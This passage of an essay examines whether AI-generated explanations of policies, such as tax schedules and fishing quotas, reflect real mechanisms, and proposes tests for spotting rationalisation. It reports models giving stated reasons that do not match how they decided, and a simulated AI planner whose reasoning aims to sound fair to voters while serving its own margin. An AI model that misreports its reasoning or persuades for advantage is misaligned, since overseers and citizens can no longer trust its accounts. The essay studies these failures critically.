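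If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, they remove a quarter of the errors, which is a gain of 25%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained real information. But the models' average gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas, which are arguably more like policy questions than medical diagnosis is.

In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the reasonable-sounding principle it had stated doesn't describe how it decided.

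Changing a model's input is often more reliable than asking the model for a reason. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator edited prompts to find out what caused odd behaviour. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Repeating the test matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging an explanation by a single run.

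Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured changes as evidence. They don't treat the investigator's written explanations as established, even when these are based on such experiments. They also trained models to write such explanations. The models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger than those from another model's explanations of the same answers. Karvonen's team found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's.

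Larger models may be better at explaining themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for an edit that would change their own answer. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints.

### A tax schedule with a rationale attached

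These results matter for public policy because researchers now use language models as optimisers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one to set taxes for 100 simulated workers, which were also language models with invented biographies. This planner reads past tax rates and their welfare scores, then proposes changes. With the seven US tax brackets, its schedule raised the welfare measure by 93% compared with actual US rates. A schedule based on the Saez approach, found by searching a grid of nearby rates, raised it by 114%.

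Karten and colleagues argue that their planner remains interpretable because it works in natural language and exposes its rationales. But when a model explains a schedule it has already produced, it generates the explanation in a separate computation that starts from the schedule. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation uses the information that led to the decision.

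Asking for reasons before a decision can change the decision. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. A government that asked its planner to explain first might therefore get a different tax schedule.

Even a faithful rationale would explain only why the model proposed those rates, not why they work. A model might lower the top rate based on a prediction that high earners will then work more, and its rationale might report this accurately. But the schedule might succeed for another reason, such as letting middle earners keep more of their income. The rationale is therefore still a guess about the economy and needs the same checks as an economist's guess.

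When Karten and colleagues removed the sentence telling the planner to settle on schedules that had scored well, welfare fell from 84.9% of the best achievable level to 63.0%. This suggests that the search depended on keeping what had worked, which requires no theory of taxation and which an economic rationale would probably leave out. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that predict shoppers' behaviour. Their rationales tended to give a sensible-sounding account of a decision instead of the regularity that the model had learned from the data.

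In another version of the tax simulation, workers elect the planner. One candidate's published reasoning includes the claim that its plan "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". If votes decide which planner stays, the search selects for persuasive platforms, whether or not they are true. Karten and colleagues warn that people could misuse the system to produce persuasive but problematic economic narratives.

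Researchers may also supply a rationale when the planner gives none. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model the incomes and wealth of 50 simulated households and asked it for seven tax rates and nothing else, adding "Keep the thinking process to yourself". Over 120 simulated months, the model's taxes scored higher on equality multiplied by productivity than US rates, a Saez schedule or no tax.

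The team attributes this to two mechanisms, high equality and dynamic flexibility. Equality is half of the score, so citing it mostly restates the success. Flexibility is a causal claim, but the team says Saez taxation also adjusts over time. They attribute Saez taxation's worse result to higher rates on lower incomes, and the US system's to its rigidity. These reasons could all be right, but the team chose them after seeing the results.

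Freezing the model's tax rates at their averages would have tested the claim about flexibility. The advantage might well have remained, since the AI Economist's planner did just as well when Gasztowtt and colleagues hid the state of the economy from it.

### Five tests

An office can use five tests to check whether an explanation supports a policy or only rationalises it. An explanation can wrongly pass or fail any one test, but one that is merely fluent is unlikely to pass all five.

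As in process tracing, the office should write down its story before it sees the data that will test it, so that nobody can adjust one to fit the other. This only works if the story is specific, because "closures will improve the health of the bay" would fit almost any data, however early the office wrote it down. A story thought of later can still be true. The staff, for example, thought of copying only after the rule had come out best.

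The explanation should also predict where the policy will fail. Rival explanations all account for the policy's success, because people wrote them to fit it, so they are more likely to differ in the failures they predict. Some failures don't help to choose between them, however. If boats can go round the headland and keep fishing the same stock during a closure, the closure should fail whether its usual effect comes from copying or from spawning.

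Next, someone should make a change that, according to the explanation, would remove the advantage. This test needs a comparison, because banning all fishing would remove the advantage whatever had caused it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows how to include one. Small language models chose between candidates and named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying that fact or, for comparison, an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

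In three models, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). Three other models did not clearly show this effect. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile that the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a comparison, it would have been easy to credit the missing fact with effects that any added sentence could have had.

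A true explanation can fail this test if another cause replaces the one that was switched off. Skippers who could no longer copy their own landings might copy their neighbours' instead, and the advantage would remain.

The fourth test is whether people who don't know the results can explain a losing policy as convincingly as a winning one. The office gives these writers one winning policy and three losing policies from the same search. They write the best explanation they can for each, assuming that it won. Other readers then guess from the explanations which policy really won. If they are right only about 25% of the time, as they would be by chance, a persuasive explanation is no evidence that a policy works.

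A separate group should guess from the rules alone, since experts may recognise a good rule without any explanation. The office also needs several sets of rules, not just many readers, because everyone who reads the same set judges the same four explanations. Language models make this test easy to run, since they can explain hundreds of losing tax schedules as fluently as the winning one.

A false explanation can pass this test. Before the CAST trial, doctors would surely have found the case for drugs that suppress extra heartbeats more convincing than any case for a placebo. A true explanation can fail it if a talented writer invents a more convincing one for a losing policy.

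Finally, the links should have independent evidence, because otherwise the explanation may describe only the simulator. A false explanation can also pass this test. Decades of good research could show that fish breed better when undisturbed, and spawning would still not be the main reason the rule wins.

### Two explanations of the four-year closure

Suppose the harbour office asks a language model why the closures work, and the model answers that periodic rest restores the bay's natural balance and makes the fishery more resilient. The office's own explanation is that a closure leaves skippers with no recent landings to copy. Suppose also that the office has traced what happened after the oil spill and found that the records matched its predictions. For the comparison with a losing policy, the office uses a rule that halved the quota every fourth year instead of closing the bay.

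| Test | Skippers have nothing to copy | Rest restores natural balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the deciding data | Yes. The office wrote down what ice orders and illegal catches should show before it opened the oil-spill records | No. The model wrote it after the rule had won, and almost any record would fit |
| Predicts where the policy fails | Where skippers plan from many years of logbooks | Nowhere. After a failure, one could always say that the bay needed more rest |
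| Names a change that removes the advantage | Switching off copying, which removes all ten tonnes | None. The closest change, removing the extra young fish, costs one tonne |
| Is hard to match for a losing policy | Yes. Under the halved quota, skippers still had landings to copy | No. The same sentence fits the halved quota just as well |
| Has independent evidence for its links | Smaller ice orders and lower illegal catches after the spill | Research on spawning, but nothing on "balance" |

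The language model's explanation could be true. The office could make it testable by defining "balance", perhaps as the share of old fish in the stock, and predicting how much a closure should change that share.

The copying explanation could still be wrong about planned closures, because skippers who know the bay will close next year can keep this year's figures and copy them when it reopens.

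## Whether insisting on a simple mechanism gives up better policies

The copying explanation of the bay's closures fits in a sentence, and so does the rule it explains. But an optimiser could also return a rule that sets the quota from forty measurements at once, lands more fish than any rule people can read, and does worse whenever anyone shortens it. An office that demanded a simple account of every policy would have to turn this one down. The objection to that demand goes like this:

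1. Some policies owe part of their advantage to interactions that no short rule captures.
2. People can check a policy only if they can state it as a short rule.
3. So an office that adopts only policies it can check gives up those advantages.

If a short rule can always do as well as a long one, requiring a short rule only adds the work of finding it. If people can check long rules too, the office can stop requiring short ones and still check everything.

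A rule can also be shorter or longer than the explanation of why it works. The surrogate in the common-pool game is one line long, but it works through exclusions, a gradual refilling of the pool and readmissions. A shop's price list may run to thousands of lines and succeed for the simple reason that different customers want different things. The objection is about the length of rules, so much of it would not apply to an office that asked only for a short explanation.

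### When many rules do equally well

Complicated models are often unnecessary for prediction. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, which released data on borrowers for a competition in explaining opaque models. The organisers thought no readable model could predict defaults accurately. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, and a decision tree with only seven endpoints was right about 72%.

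The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crime differently. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) worked out when the good models must include a simple one. They count a model as good if its error is within a small margin of the best model's error.

Suppose 1% of all models are good, and the simple models are like a random sample of all models. Then 459 simple models have a 99% chance of including at least one good one. If only one model in 100,000 is good, it takes about 460,000 simple models to reach the same probability.

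Semenova and colleagues admit that random sampling is an artificial assumption, and they prove another version without it. That version has three conditions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, within some distance *δ*.
- Models that are close together have similar errors.
- The good models are numerous enough to fill whole regions of radius *δ*.

Each of those regions must then contain a simple model, and that model is good because every model in the region is good. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

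They also assume that the data are independent draws from a fixed source, whereas a policy changes the situations it is later applied to. Small changes to a policy can also have large effects. In the invented bay where fish spawned in May, changing two decisions out of 200 lost nine of the ten extra tonnes. A short rule existed there too, but we could not have inferred that from this theory.

The argument from many good models is stronger for the bay with two fishing grounds. The choice of ground made no difference on 160 days, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ equally good rules, and one of them is "south when the current is cold, otherwise north". The argument therefore works best where most decisions hardly matter and is weakest where a few matter a great deal.

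Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, extended the Rashomon effect to policies. They trained several neural networks on the same expert decisions and used formal verification to find networks that behaved identically but differed in which inputs they relied on most. Since these networks all make the same decisions, none of them is a simpler policy than the others, so the study doesn't settle whether insisting on a simple mechanism gives up better policies.

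In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin attributes the abundance of good models to noise. When outcomes are partly random, complex models fit random variation in the data, so simple models predict new cases about as well. She notes that the effect may be weaker in problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where very complex networks dominate.

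Policy search has features of both. An optimiser can rerun its simulator until the randomness averages out, so noise inside the simulator does little to favour simple rules. But the human data behind the virtual players are noisy, and so are trials with people. Noise in a trial can also make two rules look equally good when they aren't.

Rudin and colleagues also point out that a model's decisions contain no noise, so approximating a model that has already been chosen generally means trading accuracy for simplicity, even if the original problem involved no such trade-off. Analysts who fail to distil a learned rule into a simple one therefore haven't shown that every simple rule is worse. A good simple rule might make quite different decisions, and to find it they would have to search for simple rules that score well rather than ones that imitate the learned rule.

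### Where short menus fail

Economists who study selling have found cases where limits on complexity are very costly. *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) considers one seller and one buyer. The seller knows how likely the buyer is to have each combination of values for the goods, but not the buyer's actual values. The seller offers a menu in which each entry has a price and gives the buyer some chance of getting each good. When there is only one good, the best menu is a single fixed price.

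Suppose a seller has two paintings, a landscape and a portrait. With probability 100/101, the buyer values the landscape at 1 coin and the portrait at nothing. With probability 1/101, she values the portrait at 100 coins and the landscape at nothing. If the seller offers only the pair, the best price is 1 coin, which the buyer always pays. If the seller instead prices the landscape at 1 coin and the portrait at 100, each earns 100/101 of a coin on average, or about 1.98 coins in total, so a second menu entry nearly doubles the revenue.

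The seller can keep adding entries by offering lotteries, such as the landscape for certain and a 40% chance of the portrait. Hart and Nisan prove that if the values of two goods can be correlated, no limit on menu length guarantees any positive share of the best possible revenue. For example, every menu of up to a million entries earns less than 1% of what a longer one could earn under some distribution of values.

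This supports the premise about interactions, but the extreme losses need buyers whose values differ enormously. When the value of each of two goods lies between *L* and *H*, Hart and Nisan show that a menu can earn at least a share 1 − *ε* of the optimum if its number of entries *m* satisfies

*m* ≥ (*c*/*ε*⁵) · log²(*H*/(*Lε*))

where *c* is a constant. If the ratio of the highest value to the lowest rises from a thousand to a million, the required menu grows at most fourfold. Precision is more expensive, since halving the loss that the seller will accept multiplies the requirement by at least 32.

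A long menu can also have a short description. A shop that sells 20 goods separately offers 1,048,575 possible purchases but needs only 20 prices. Partly for this reason, Hart and Nisan call the length of the menu a crude measure of complexity. Their proof that the seller may need to offer a great many options doesn't rule out a short formula that generates them.

Simple mechanisms do much better when the buyer's values are independent, meaning that what a buyer would pay for one good doesn't help predict what they would pay for the others. *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) describes a buyer whose value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 100 goods sold separately, the best price is ½ each, which earns 25 on average. But the total value of all 100 is nearly always close to 50, so a bundle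 of all the goods priced at 44 sells about 98% of the time and earns about 43 on average.

Bundling can do badly when the total is less predictable. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, with independent values, the better of selling goods separately and selling them as one bundle always earns at least a fixed share of the optimum, however many goods there are. The best guarantee so far, from Huang (2026) in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions*, is that this share is at least 1/2.645, or about 38%. Huang also constructs a case in which the better of the two earns less than 1/2.11 of the optimum, or about 47%.

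A guarantee of 38% still allows a large loss. In Huang's worst case, the seller loses more than half the revenue by considering only two simple schemes. A third simple scheme, dividing the goods into three bundles and pricing each one, recovers much of that loss.

Huang also finds that adding a bidder can be worth more than refining the rule. For a common class of value distributions, a plain auction of the whole bundle with two bidders earns at least as much as any scheme, however elaborate, could earn from one. The auctioneer doesn't need to know how likely the different values are.

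The variables a social policy depends on are rarely independent. Skill, wealth and health tend to be correlated, as do the sizes of neighbouring fish stocks. These theorems therefore show that the premise about interactions can be true, and under which conditions the loss is limited, but estimating the size of the loss requires a model of the specific policy.

### Taxes that depend only on age

Economists have made such an estimate for income tax. Farhi and Werning (2013), in *Insurance and Taxation over the Life Cycle*, modelled people who work for 40 years and don't know in advance how well their careers will go. Taxes act partly as insurance, because people whose careers go badly pay less. The government can't observe how productive anyone is, so it has to leave people a reason to work. The best tax in this model depends on a person's whole earnings history.

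No tax office could easily explain a schedule like that. Farhi and Werning compared it with flat tax rates on earnings and savings that change only with age. On average, the optimal tax on earnings rises from about 0% at the start of a career to 37% at retirement, and the best age-dependent rates were nearly the same as these averages. Compared with the full optimum, the simpler system costs people about 0.15% of their lifetime consumption, or $3,000 for someone who consumes $2 million over a lifetime. With the best rates that ignore age, the loss is about 0.3%.

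Their slides for a talk on the same work, Farhi and Werning (2020), *Insurance and Taxation Over the Life Cycle*, give the gains over having no taxes at all:

| Tax system | Gain over no taxes | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the whole earnings history | 3.43% | 100% |
| Flat rates that change with age | 3.30% | 96% |
| The same flat rates at every age | 2.71% | 79% |

Measured against flat rates that never change, the age-dependent system keeps 82% of the additional gain.

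The loss from ignoring age is more than twice as large in the slides as in the article, 0.72 percentage points against about 0.3. The figures may assume different amounts of uncertainty about earnings. The flat rates were also chosen differently. Those in the slides are averages of the optimal rates, while those in the article come from a direct search for the best flat rates. Some of the difference may arise because averaging, a kind of distillation, imitates the complicated rule and misses a better simple rule that a direct search would find.

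Weinzierl (2008), in *The Surprising Power of Age-Dependent Taxes*, also found large gains from letting taxes depend on age, both in absolute terms and relative to the full optimum. However, Farhi and Werning cite a study by Fukushima that reported substantial gains from a fully optimal system over a flat tax with an exemption, though that comparison did not include age-dependent taxes. The simulations in the slides gave everyone the same prospects at the start of their career. In a country where people start out very unequal, a tax that depends only on age might fall further short of the full optimum.

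The complicated optimum was useful here even though nobody needs to adopt it. It showed that age was the most useful thing to add to a flat tax, and it gave an upper limit to compare the simple system against. An office could use an optimiser in the same way, to find out which factors a short rule should depend on.

### Checking a rule that nobody can summarise

Even where every short rule loses something, the objection also depends on people being unable to check a long one. Some checks don't require reading the rule. Software verified that the large decision trees for the simulated drones had a low risk of collision, although nobody could have taken in their thousands of questions.

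A rule doesn't have to be short for its causal links to be checked, either. If the office believes that its forty-measurement rule works through 30 links, it can look for independent evidence on each of them. But to be 90% confident that 30 independent links all hold, it would need about 99.65% confidence in each, which it will almost never get. Testing a long chain is therefore a good way to find weak links, but it is seldom enough to establish the whole explanation.

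The office can also try the rule in stages. Suppose there are 40 inlets, each landing ten tonnes a year, and the new rule would halve the catch. If the office adopts it everywhere for three years, the boats lose 600 tonnes. If it tries the rule in two inlets first, they lose 30 tonnes over the same period, and the office can then drop the rule. It should decide in advance what result would end the trial, because people can always argue that a complicated rule needs more time.

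Introducing a rule in stages protects against harms that appear quickly and on a small scale. It doesn't reveal that the rule slowly reduces the number of old fish, or that fish prices will collapse once every inlet follows it. If the office knew the causal mechanism, it would know to watch for these effects. If it doesn't, it can put short limits around the long rule, for example by never letting the quota exceed a fifth of the surveyed stock. The skippers and the public can understand the limit even if they can't understand how the rule sets quotas within it, and the office can measure how much the limit reduces the catch.

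People can sometimes learn from a system that offers no short rule. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept a pattern only if it was largely absent from human games and another network could learn it from example positions.

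Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions. They learned from examples, without anyone first reducing the patterns to a formula.

This is encouraging but limited evidence against the premise that only short rules can be checked. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The researchers had also discarded any pattern that another network couldn't learn. And the grandmasters learned to find the moves, but this doesn't show that they could explain why the moves win.

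Chess is also an unusually easy case because the program trains on the real game. A grandmaster therefore has good reason to assume that a puzzling AlphaZero move is strong. A policy optimiser trains on a simulator, so an official could spend months trying to understand a puzzling quota that results from an error in the simulator.

### Gains that ought to disappear

Simplifying a rule can remove the part that exploited such an error. Searching only short rules also helps, because there are far fewer of them than long ones, and so fewer chances for an error to make a rule look better than it is. In the earlier example of a thousand equally good rules, random errors made the winner look about 16 tonnes better than average. With ten candidates the figure would be about 8 tonnes, and with a million about 24.

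Choosing a short rule over a long one should therefore count as a loss only if the long rule performs clearly better in the simulator.

A short rule can exploit errors too. "Close the bay every fourth year" would fail completely if real skippers didn't copy last year's landings. The gains lost by simplifying a rule can also be real. The retrained common-pool rule beat its one-line surrogate among real people, though only the retrained rule had benefited from new data. In the game with 50 overlapping pools, however, a distilled rule outlasted the learned one. A lower score after simplification therefore doesn't show whether the lost gain was real or came from exploiting errors.

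### Rules that people can follow

A simulation can also understate the benefit of simple rules because its virtual players never get confused. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and the best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to you. With perfectly rational bidders, both auctions produce the same winner and price.

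Shengwu Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explained why real people find the ascending auction easier. A strategy is obviously dominant if, when a player first departs from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if every player has such a strategy.

Suppose a painting is worth 40 coins to you. In the ascending auction, if you quit at 30, you get nothing. If you stay until 40, the worst you can do is also get nothing. Past 40, staying can only lose you money, so you can see what to do without thinking about the other bidders. In the sealed auction, a bid of 50 might win the painting for 5 coins, a gain of 35, while an honest bid of 40 might lose. The honest bid is still the better strategy, but to see why, you have to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival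 bids.

In Li's laboratory experiments, people made fewer mistakes under the obviously strategy-proof versions of the rules he tested. An optimiser that tested auctions on rational simulated bidders would have given both versions of the auction the same score. If it had found a third version that scored slightly higher but was much harder to follow, it would have chosen that one, and real bidders might have made enough mistakes to wipe out the gain.

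Li's condition concerns how easily people can see what to do, which doesn't always require a short rule. A long tax code could still make it plain to workers that honest reporting is their best option. But people who can't work out how their choices affect the outcome under a rule will find it hard to be sure that no trick would do better.

Clear rules may also affect whether people cooperate at all. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, cite research by Steinmo and D'Attoma, including data from Sweden and the United States, which found that people tended to obey laws and trust institutions more where the rules were clear, coherent and consistently applied. This is weaker evidence than Li's experiments because countries with clear rules differ from others in many ways, but it concerns actual taxpayers.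 A simulator trained on short games for money would miss an effect on trust that takes years to develop.

### What the public may be owed

Some people would object to an unreadable rule even if it worked perfectly. A skipper who loses her licence has reason to want to apply the rule to her own case, so that she can plan ahead and appeal if the office makes a mistake. An explanation written afterwards may not let her do this. Rudin and colleagues point out that a lender can tell an applicant that two factors led to a refusal when others did, or can name the right factors without saying how it used them, and the applicant has no way of knowing.

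They recommend readable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, with exceptions such as when building one is impractical. For noisy outcomes such as loan defaults, a readable model may predict almost as accurately as a complex one. It is less certain how much worse a readable policy would perform, so the recommendation is harder to apply to policies without measuring the difference.

Mökander and Schroeder raise a different worry with a thought experiment in which a state uses AI to set taxes to reduce inequality. They conclude that such a system is possible, but that it would crowd out other political values and override citizens' own sense of what they owe one another. A short rule wouldn't remove this worry, because the state could impose an optimiser's one-line tax just as easily as a complicated one. They also see a benefit in having to write down the system's goal explicitly,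 because the public can then debate it even if the resulting rule is hard to read.

People's claim to a readable rule seems strongest when the rule singles individuals out, for example by withholding a payment or revoking a licence. It is weaker when the rule sets one quota for the whole bay, because skippers mostly need to know the quota in good time. It doesn't follow in either case that the public is owed a simple rule no matter how much worse its results are. If an unreadable pandemic policy would reliably prevent thousands of deaths, many citizens would presumably accept it. But they can only make that choice if someone has found out how much worse the readable version would do.

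### Measuring what simplicity costs

To measure how much worse a simple rule performs, analysts first need the best short rule they can find. They should try training one directly on the objective as well as distilling one from the learned rule, and they should fit the short and learned rules to the same data. Otherwise they may blame simplicity for a loss that comes from poor imitation or an outdated setting.

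They should then measure the gap between the long and the short rule in the simulator used to train both, in simulators that other teams built, and among real people. If the long rule leads by six tonnes per inlet in its own simulator, comparing that lead with the gap in the other settings shows what kind of gain is lost by choosing the short rule.

| Gap in the training simulator | Gap in outside simulators | Gap among real people | Most likely reading |
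|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | A real gain, which the short rule gives up |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | An error in the training simulator |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | An error that the simulators share, or people respond better to the short rule |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | A real gain that the outside simulators miss |

The third row is ambiguous, but analysts can resolve the ambiguity by varying what people are told. One group follows the long rule and reads only a description of its aim. A second group follows the short rule and reads the same description, and a third follows the short rule and reads a full explanation. Comparing the first two groups measures the difference between the rules themselves. Comparing the second and third measures the benefit of understanding the rule, which is an advantage of the short rule if the long one can't be explained.

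Detecting a small difference between two rules takes a large trial. If yearly catches vary between inlets with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, a trial needs about 11 inlets under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-tonne difference, and about 390 to have the same chance of detecting a one-tonne difference. An office that can run only the smaller trial can still learn whether the simple rule performs much worse.

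The office can do better by looking at where the rules disagree. Suppose the long rule's average advantage of one tonne comes entirely from cold springs, which occur one year in five, when landings under it are five tonnes higher. If the office runs the trial only in a cold spring, it needs about 16 inlets under each rule instead of 390. It can also check old records for signs that fish and skippers behave in cold springs as the simulator assumes.
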